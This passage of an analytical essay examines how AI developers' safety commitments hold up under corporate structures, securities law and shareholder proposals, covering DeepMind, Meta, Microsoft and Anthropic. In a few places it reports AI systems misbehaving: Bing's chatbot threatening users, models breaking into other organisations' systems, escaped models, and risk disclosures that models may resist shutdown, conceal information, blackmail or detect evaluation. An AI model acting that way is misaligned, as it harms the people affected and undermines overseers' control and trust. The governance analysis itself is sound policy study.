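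Shah gave similar reasons for choosing Hastings, praising his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing the social challenges of AI, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. These are good reasons to trust his intentions, but they give little indication of whether he could recognise an inadequate test of a model's ability to help build a weapon.

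The same is true of the trust's other choices. Kreps came from software, Liddell from government and business, and Narasimhan from medicine. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which is a fair description of its appointments so far. Good governance can still help safety, for instance if the directors demand honest reports and refuse to approve what they don't understand. But directors without technical knowledge depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to know which questions to ask.

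The trustees have one useful source of information that doesn't depend on their directors. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. This presumably gives the trustees time to act through the board. The notice is most useful for a change of control, which Fontaine and Bernanke are well qualified to assess. To judge whether a model was too dangerous to transfer, the trustees would need someone to explain the risks, and the people who know the model best work for Anthropic.

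## Do AI labs inside Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft keep commitments better or worse?

Anthropic has trustees and OpenAI has a foundation, but the labs inside Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft answer only to corporate managers. One can reasonably argue that this makes them either better or worse at keeping safety commitments.

The optimistic argument is that a lab inside a very profitable company doesn't need to raise money, so no outside investor can punish it for delaying a model. Its parent already employs lawyers, security engineers and compliance staff who have dealt with regulators for years. The parent also has a lot to lose, since an accident with a chatbot could damage a search engine or an office suite that earns billions. If this is right, labs owned by rich companies should publish their safety reports on time and find it easier than OpenAI or Anthropic to hold a model back.

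The pessimistic argument is that the executives who run the search engine and the office suite want new models quickly and may outrank the head of the lab. A safety team that loses an argument with them has nobody outside management to turn to. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also have no legally binding public mission, so they lack even the modest legal backing of a benefit corporation. In Nevada, the attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If this argument is right, we would expect the three companies to drop commitments that get in the way of a product.

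### DeepMind's bid for independence

Lévesque observes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives. Google is the only one of the three that never built a legal structure around that idea, although DeepMind's founders spent years asking for one.

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014 for $400 million, according to Sifted. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the deal closed. It would have put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine*, describes co-founder Mustafa Suleyman as the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for such a board. Google never said who sat on the board.

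DeepMind's managers then sought a new legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The Journal reported that the founders didn't think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had become one, Google might have paid for its research in return for a licence to use the results. Google could still have threatened to stop paying, but it would have had no shares to vote to replace DeepMind's directors. The licence could have ruled out certain uses, and DeepMind could have sued to enforce it.

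Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google paid for nearly everything it did and in 2019 had written off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed. A rich parent company frees a lab from fundraising, but it also leaves the lab with a single funder that can refuse its requests.

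Google had not kept outside reviewers for long in other cases either. In March 2019 it announced an external council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later after employees objected to one of its members. DeepMind had an independent panel to review its work with British hospitals, and had promised in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. When Google moved to absorb the health team in 2018, DeepMind disbanded the panel, which was supposed to check on that promise. DeepMind said the hospitals still controlled the data, and there is no evidence that Google broke the promise.

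Independence might not have changed much for DeepMind. OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power in 2023 than DeepMind had ever asked for, and it still couldn't make its dismissal of Sam Altman last. DeepMind also kept considerable practical freedom until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other AI lab. Hassabis, who ran the combined lab, told Mallaby around that time that "this is wartime", because OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google had plenty of money, so competition alone was enough to make it hurry.

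In August 2026 Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day control and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026) that they feared the end of the "firewall" between the lab and its parent. Google replied that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. No legal structure protects that autonomy, so Google's management can withdraw it.

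DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model comes close to one, staff draw up a response for approval by DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three councils are part of the company whose release they would delay, though they may be well informed.

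### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google didn't publish a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. The card was six pages long and left out the results of the tests for dangerous capabilities that DeepMind runs under its own framework. Fuller results came more than a month after the release.

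Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

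It is debatable whether this was a breach, because neither the White House commitment to report on new models nor the Seoul pledge to be open about how companies apply their frameworks set a deadline. Google's defence is still weak. A model's risk to the public depends on how many people can use it and for what, and this one was open to everybody. If developers can decide for themselves what counts as a release, they can delay their reports indefinitely without breaking the commitment.

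OpenAI did no better, though it was still under nonprofit control. It took almost three months to publish its safety report on GPT-4o, and in April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Google's three-week delay was shorter, but it still counts against the idea that a big company's compliance staff make its safety reports punctual, because Google had more than enough people to finish a short document before launch.

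### The pledge on weapons

Google openly dropped its promise not to pursue AI for weapons. It had published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. On the same day, DeepMind tightened its Frontier Safety Framework by publishing a more detailed version.

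Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave Google's explanation in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which are real constraints but much looser than a ban.

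According to TIME, DeepMind's leaders agreed to the 2014 sale on the condition that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. The independent structure DeepMind wanted might have given the lab a right to refuse such work. But Hassabis would probably have been one of the people deciding whether to use that right, and he put his name to the change. He might have decided differently as the head of an independent organisation, but it's impossible to know.

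OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, a year before Google. Anthropic accepted a costly dispute with the US Department of War in 2026 over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies with public-interest structures therefore acted differently on this issue, and Google acted much like OpenAI.

### Zuckerberg's control of Meta

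Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Alphabet's founders have majority voting control, but neither of them is chief executive, so Sundar Pichai, who holds that job, answers to them. Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive. Meta's directors can question his decisions, but he has the votes to replace them.

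Meta's frontier safety framework doesn't limit Mark Zuckerberg much. In the first version, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level if it couldn't reduce the risk, and not to release a model at the "high" level. But a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. Suppose a new model could guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. If Meta's reviewers concluded that a competitor's model could do the same, the promise to stop wouldn't apply. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. By the summer of 2026 Meta had published a more detailed framework, but Meta's own managers still apply it.

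Meta's chatbot rules also suggest that a large compliance staff may not be much of a safeguard. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them. The document concerned consumer products, however, not frontier risks.

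Meta also kept the weights of Muse Spark, the model it launched in April 2026, private because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. This was sensible, because publishing weights can't be undone and anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards. By August Meta planned to open the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) calls its most advanced model on the market. Meta may have found ways to make the release safer in the meantime, but it didn't have to convince a trust or outside committee that it had.

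In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay as a reason the industry didn't need to slow down together. If his account is right, a founder whom nobody can dismiss gave up some speed for safety, which counts against the view that the threat of dismissal makes companies keep their commitments. But the claim is his own, and he had a motive to make it while other companies' leaders were calling for restraint.

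Zuckerberg's wider views make the delay look like an exception. Days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, he published an essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The following month he criticised labs that train more advanced models without releasing them, which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He argues that if one AI can break into computers, everyone should have an AI to defend their own. He can consistently delay a model until its safeguards work and still oppose labs that keep models to themselves. But keeping a promise not to release a dangerous model may require withholding it indefinitely, and the person who would make that decision at Meta thinks withholding models is itself dangerous.

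Meta can build careful products. Muse, the personal agent it launched in September, can propose an action such as sending an email, but a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reports that Meta's executives worried about asking too often, since people who approve every small step may stop reading the requests. This is good security engineering of the kind a rich parent company can supply. Meta has a commercial reason to protect its customers this way, but it lacks that reason when the likely victims are strangers.

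### Microsoft's shared safety board

For years the most capable models in Microsoft's products came from OpenAI, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft told the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021, well before any law or public commitment required them. A model that crossed a capability threshold the companies had agreed on had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company put it into a product. GPT-4 went through this process.

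Microsoft apparently ran at least one test without the board's prior approval. Before launching its Bing chatbot worldwide in February 2023, it tested chatbots on users in India. When one user, Gupta, suggested sharing screenshots of a disturbing conversation, the chatbot replied that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid", according to Fortune (2023). In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted at the time. According to The New York Times, Microsoft later acknowledged that it had run small trials with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

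It is still in dispute whether Sam Altman kept the test from the directors. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected that allegation, according to Windows Central. Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI was an agreement between two companies that both wanted to sell the product, and it had no outside member and no penalty for skipping a review.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times. Microsoft released it anyway. The chatbot gave wrong answers and threatened some users or declared love to them, and within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said of the strange behaviour that "these are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab". But an earlier version had treated Gupta in much the same way months before.

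None of this broke a public safety commitment, because the first major ones came in July 2023. But it is still the clearest example among the three companies of a product launch taking priority over a safety review. It is a poor example of a parent overruling its lab, since the lab belonged to another company, but the commercial pressure was the same.

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. It covers models' ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to hack, and to act autonomously. Microsoft tests its most capable models for early signs of these abilities and examines a model more closely if it finds any. A model rated high or critical risk needs safeguards that reduce the risk before release. Microsoft also promised to pause development if it found a risk that it couldn't reduce enough. Management also makes the final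 decision at Microsoft, through executive officers or people they appoint.

Microsoft has barely had to test that promise, because its own models have trailed the leaders'. Suleyman, who had pushed Google for an ethics board, led Inflection, a public benefit corporation, before joining Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that threatened to escape human control. But Microsoft lacks the independent oversight he wanted at Google.

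### How the three compare

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could dismiss the parent's chief executive | The board, which the founders' votes elect | In effect nobody, since Zuckerberg controls the votes | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect |
| Who approves a risky model | Internal councils | A leadership team | Executive officers or their delegates |
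| Main use of the models | Search, cloud and office software | Social apps, a personal agent and open models | Office software and cloud, largely with OpenAI's models |
| Clearest lapse or retreat | Late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro; end of the weapons pledge | Approval of harmful chatbot rules | GPT-4 test before the safety board's review |
| Clearest restraint | Chatbot kept from the public until 2023 | Muse model delayed in 2026 | Bing conversations shortened after launch |

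Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. In December 2022 its leaders told employees that a chatbot that made things up posed more reputational risk to a company of Google's size than to a startup, according to CNBC. Google's restraint is the best evidence for the optimistic prediction, but it lasted only until ChatGPT became popular, and Google released its own chatbot within months. OpenAI, the company that ended the industry's caution, was controlled by a nonprofit. Mallaby attributes its hasty release of ChatGPT to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

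The pessimistic prediction fits the cases since 2023 better, but it doesn't explain the differences between the three companies. Microsoft's shareholders could replace its chief executive, Satya Nadella, while Meta's can't remove Zuckerberg, yet Microsoft ran the unreviewed test and Meta delayed a model. The companies' products explain more of the differences. In early 2023, Microsoft was rushing to take search traffic from Google. Meta gives models away, so its hardest decisions are about releasing weights it can't take back. Google sells to governments, which gave it a commercial reason to drop its weapons pledge, and Meta largely lacked that reason at the time.

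Google also scores closer to OpenAI than to Meta on the Future of Life Institute's index. If being a division of a listed company strongly affected how a lab keeps its commitments, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft should be more alike than they are. Three companies are too few to tell how much of the variation comes from founders, products or luck, but a lot of it has nothing to do with the legal form they share.

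The largest sacrifices haven't come from labs with rich parent companies either. OpenAI depends on investors and was preparing to list its shares when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Google missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro that year, but Nolan treats the delays as a sign of trouble at the lab, not of caution. In June, two of Google's best-known researchers left for competitors, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. Engineers blamed the departures partly on colleagues who wanted shares in rivals before those companies went public. Alphabet can't match that attraction because it has been listed for more than twenty years.

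## Do securities law and shareholder proposals make listed companies keep AI commitments?

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have no trustees above them, but because they are listed on the stock market, investors can sue them over misleading statements and shareholders can put resolutions to a vote at the annual meeting. The same has been true of SpaceX since June 2026 and Anthropic since November. These rights exist to protect people who own or trade shares, so they protect a safety commitment only when breaking it hurts investors.

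### How a safety promise becomes a securities matter

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to publish regular reports that include risk factors, which are warnings about what could harm the business. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule can apply to interviews and published safety frameworks as well as filings.

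Suppose an AI developer tells investors that it completes every test in its safety framework before each release. It then skips two tests on a new model, a newspaper reports this, and the shares fall 8%. People who bought shares between the statement and the article could sue. They would have to show that the statement was false and material, that managers knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true, that the buyers relied on it, and that they lost money because the truth came out.

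The requirement that investors show a loss is a serious obstacle to enforcing safety promises. If a company skips the tests it promised and releases a popular model a month early, its shares may rise, and investors would then have no loss to claim for, however dangerous the model is.

The developer could also argue that its statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a suit against the insurer Cigna on this ground because the company had described its commitment to following the rules only in general terms. "We complete every test before release" is specific enough to be false, but "we take safety seriously" probably isn't.

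Openly revising a promise is safer still, because a developer that drops the two tests and corrects its filings has misled nobody.

Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected listed companies' plans and forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it may not protect Dario Amodei's pledge, made on Anthropic's first trading day, to pace the company's training and deployment. Anthropic could still argue that the pledge was vague, and a plaintiff would have to prove that Amodei didn't mean it when he made it.

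The SEC can bring its own cases, and prosecutors can charge deliberate fraud. Only people who bought or sold shares can bring private suits under Rule 10b-5, which excludes the public and shareholders who merely held their shares.

Buyers in a public offering have a stronger claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, because the company is liable for a false statement in its registration documents even if it believed the statement. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the software company Slack, that they must trace their shares to the registered offering. That could be difficult for Anthropic's shareholders because, according to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so their shares mixed with those Anthropic had just sold.

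### Exaggerated AI and broken safety promises

Most regulatory action on AI claims so far concerns companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, which the SEC calls AI washing. In March 2024 two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which needed human help with most orders. Three months later prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by claiming to automate purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

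Private plaintiffs have followed the same pattern. Stanford's securities litigation database recorded 15 class actions over AI claims in 2024, up from seven in 2023. In 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had overstated how soon it could deliver an improved Siri, its voice assistant. These plaintiffs complained that the AI was worse or later than promised, so the threat of such lawsuits gives a company no particular reason to test its models more carefully.

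The best precedents for a broken safety promise come from outside AI. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had assured the public the 737 MAX was safe despite knowing of a safety problem with the plane's flight-control system. Its former chief executive paid $1 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The case concerned a specific claim about a product that the company had evidence against, so an AI developer that published a reassuring safety report while withholding bad test results would be in a similar position.

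Two shareholder lawsuits against companies that now build frontier AI concern the risks they disclosed to investors. Google found in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but it didn't disclose the flaw and told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. An appeals court revived the shareholders' suit in 2021, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, settled it for $350 million in 2024. The same court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without a ruling.

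A company therefore can't safely describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. This matters for AI developers because several of their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The SEC doesn't appear to have charged any frontier developer with breaking a safety commitment, and no court appears to have held one liable to investors for doing so.

### How the companies word AI risk

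The large listed companies describe AI in their annual reports mostly as a source of legal and reputational trouble:

- Microsoft warns about flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful content, and says that poor practices by itself or others could harm customers or society.
- Alphabet says that unintended uses of its AI tools could affect human rights, privacy and employment.
- Meta lists harmful content, misinformation, discrimination and security problems.
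- Amazon says the least about safety and treats AI mainly as a matter of competition, spending and regulation.

Anthropic goes much further in its IPO filing. Few listed companies, if any, have warned that their technology could lead to human extinction, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic says that models might resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. It also admits that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits how well it can judge their safety. Some abilities may emerge only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" (quoted in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic, 2026).

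Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Those 93 pages make up about 28% of the 335-page filing. SpaceX gave about 38 of 277 pages to risk factors, or 14%, although it also had to cover rockets and satellites. The difference is only a rough guide to candour, because long risk sections are normal in listing documents and every warning makes it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid something.

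Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played the danger down in the same filing to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of keeping models under control as fairly ordinary. Both judgements can be right, since Anthropic can be franker than any other listed company and still tell investors less than its own researchers say in public. One of those researchers, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni.

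These warnings aren't promises. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will suffice. That disclosure would help Anthropic's lawyers if a model caused harm. Filings are more useful to outsiders as evidence than as commitments, because a company that has told investors about a danger can't later claim that nobody foresaw it.

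### Anthropic's warning about its mission

Anthropic also warned investors that its mission and structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even over the long term, and lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times. The company gave the example of not offering image or video generation so that it can direct computing power towards its research and safety priorities.

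Ben & Jerry's is an example of such a conflict. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, American states sold their Unilever investments, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions in market value. Fortune reports that the legal scholars Fried and Reiter use the episode to warn that people charged with protecting a company's mission can hurt both investors and the mission.

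The warning gives Anthropic's directors some protection if they delay a profitable model, because investors who bought the shares can't say they weren't told. But Anthropic also says, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026), so investors would also struggle to sue it for failing to put safety first.

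Investors don't seem to have expected large sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50. The company had told buyers that staying at the frontier involves a continuous series of new models, and Wang and Soni note that it didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research. In September, however, it said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. It also told investors that it expects the market to reward safe systems, but called the returns on its safety spending uncertain.

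### How shareholder proposals work

Shareholder proposals usually ask a company to publish a report or change a policy. Most of these votes are advisory, which means the board can ignore them even when a proposal wins 90% of the vote, although directors who do so risk losing support when they stand for re-election.

The SEC has regulated shareholder proposals since 1942. Under Rule 14a-8, a company must print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to all shareholders before the meeting. Since 2020, a shareholder has needed to hold at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, to be eligible. The company pays to distribute the proposal, so a small fund can reach every Microsoft shareholder at almost no cost. Companies may leave out some proposals, such as those about ordinary business decisions.

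For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, which said they wouldn't recommend enforcement if it did. These letters weren't binding, but they largely determined which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). SEC staff therefore often decided whether a request for an AI safety report was an "ordinary business" matter.

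### The SEC's changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals that micromanage them. That October the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that companies could exclude advisory proposals as improper under state law, and said that environmental and social ones had "epitomised the politicisation of shareholder meetings", according to Minerva Analytics' *Eliminating Environmental and Social* (2025).

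In November 2025, SEC staff stopped answering most no-action requests. In December, an executive order told the SEC to review its shareholder proposal rules (Farkas, Rosner and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review*). Companies that excluded a proposal still had to give the SEC and the shareholder 80 days' notice, but staff generally wouldn't tell them whether the exclusion was allowed.

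Shareholders turned to the courts instead. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five lawsuits over excluded proposals in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. One of them, a New York City pension fund's suit against AT&T over workforce data, ended in a settlement. A large pension fund can afford to sue, but most of the small funds and individuals who file AI proposals would struggle to.

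Staff had kept one exception, for companies that relied on Atkins's state-law argument. No company used it in the 2025–26 season, according to a footnote in the SEC (2026) staff statement of 14 August, which also ended the exception. A month later the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The public had 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

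If the SEC rescinds its shareholder proposal rule as planned, state law and each company's charter and bylaws will decide whether a shareholder proposal gets into the proxy statement. Shareholders without a right to have their proposal included could still raise it at the meeting but would generally have to send out their own materials, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The company could also vote the shares of investors who had returned its proxy card, unless they ticked a box to prevent this. State laws differ a lot, and Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets some listed companies require a proposer to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares.

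Many shareholders will probably rely more on campaigns to vote against directors, which don't need the shareholder-proposal rule. These campaigns can work at Microsoft or Amazon, where outside investors hold most of the votes. At Meta they can embarrass a director but not remove one.

### What the votes mean when a founder controls the company

When a founder votes against a proposal, the overall result makes support among other shareholders look weaker than it is. If the founder holds 60% of the votes and the proposal gets 15% of all votes, it won 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5% of the votes held by everyone else. Even if every other shareholder had backed it, it would have lost 60 to 40.

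This calculation understates outside support when some shareholders don't vote. Suppose there are 100 votes, the founder casts 60 against a proposal, and the other shareholders cast only 30 of their 40. If the proposal gets 15% of the 90 votes cast, it has 13.5 votes, which is 45% of the votes that outsiders cast.

The table applies the simple version to selected AI proposals from the 2024 and 2025 seasons, when SEC staff still gave their views on whether companies could exclude proposals. Support figures are rounded. The table assumes that the founders held 51% of the votes at Alphabet and 61% at Meta and voted against every proposal.

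| Company and meeting | Request | Support | Support outside the founders | What the company did later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% | 21% | Published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, as it had promised the White House |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% | 10% | Published a frontier safety framework in February 2025 |
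| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% | 44% | Ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the US in January 2025; published a framework in February |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 18% | 37% | Dropped its weapons pledge and published a more detailed framework in February 2025 |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 7% | 14% | The same |
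| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains training data | 36% | 36% | Nothing clearly linked to the request |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, May and June 2025 | Reports on the use of outside data in AI | Failed at all three | Not calculated | Nothing clearly linked to the request |

Outside shareholders at Meta were at least as supportive of shareholder proposals as those at Microsoft, even though total support was 17% at Meta and 36% at Microsoft. Anthropic is similar to Meta in that insiders hold much of the voting power, with its founders holding 50.1% of general votes.

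None of the proposals in the table passed, and the later changes fit other explanations better. Amazon and Meta published their frameworks in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments fell due. Microsoft's report fulfilled a promise it had made before the vote. Meta and Alphabet moved away from the spirit of what some investors wanted. In these proposals, shareholders mostly requested reports on misinformation or training data, and none asked a company to follow its framework's rules on dangerous models.

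Vote counts miss private bargains, because shareholders often withdraw a proposal when the company agrees to part of it. The SEC cites the leverage this gives shareholders as a reason against the shareholder-proposal rule, while supporters would say the rule is meant to provide that leverage. Without the rule, a small shareholder who wants a meeting about AI safety will have less to offer the company in return.

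### Meta's child-safety settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and misled the public about the harm. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised child safety at annual meetings. Since 2020 they had repeatedly asked for reports on the subject. The proposals typically got between a tenth and a fifth of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg, who has majority voting control, defeated all of them.

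Lawsuits brought by state officials achieved more. A coalition of 29 states sued Meta in 2023, and 52 state and territorial attorneys general eventually joined the effort (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*). Meta settled in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, where Zuckerberg was due to testify. New Mexico had won its own case earlier that year. The four states at trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, so Meta had a strong reason to settle.

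The deal's terms are much more demanding than the reports shareholders had requested. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across its platforms, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., hide "likes" and improve its age checks, according to Schwartz, in *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal*. A federal judge has approved the deal. Meta must pay about $12.7 billion regardless. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat pay a matching sum and accept even stricter limits.

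Shareholder votes may still have helped a little by putting complaints about child safety on the record, which made it harder for directors to say they hadn't heard them. The 2021 leaks by Frances Haugen, a former employee, probably mattered more because they showed what Meta's own researchers knew. Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, a year after the states sued, although no shareholder proposal had passed. Federal regulators had a minor role in the settlement.

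The settlement's small financial effect helps explain why shareholders are weak guardians of safety. Spread over ten years, the full $18 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Investors who cared only about returns had little reason to regret backing management.

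The states could sue because millions of children had already used the products. They relied mainly on laws against deceiving consumers and collecting children's data. California is using similar consumer law against OpenAI over its escaped models. States can bring such cases whatever a company's structure, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

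## What happens to a safety commitment when the team responsible for it is dissolved?

Lawsuits and shareholder votes put outside pressure on a company, but a safety commitment also depends on the employees who carry it out, and managers can reassign them without changing the commitment's wording.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. Eight people run the tests with their own computing budget, and no model is released until their manager signs a form. The developer then splits up the team. Three people join product groups, two move to other research and three resign. The promise stays on the website, but the budget returns to the general pool, and the three who resigned take with them their knowledge of why the more awkward tests were done. Nobody has to sign the form any more, and although employees can still complain if they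 think the tests are not thorough enough, it is no longer anyone's job to do so.

When a safety commitment lapses because the team responsible for it was dissolved, the lapse is hard to classify as either a breach or a revision, because nobody decides to drop the promise. Dissolving the team also bypasses the people who are supposed to guard the commitment. Anthropic's board, for example, had to approve changes to the company's safety framework, but moving staff is an ordinary management decision, and directors, trustees and shareholders rarely vote on those.

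A reorganization can also improve the work, since testers who sit with the people building a model may see problems sooner. The effect depends on where the team's budget, knowledge and authority went.

### The Superalignment team

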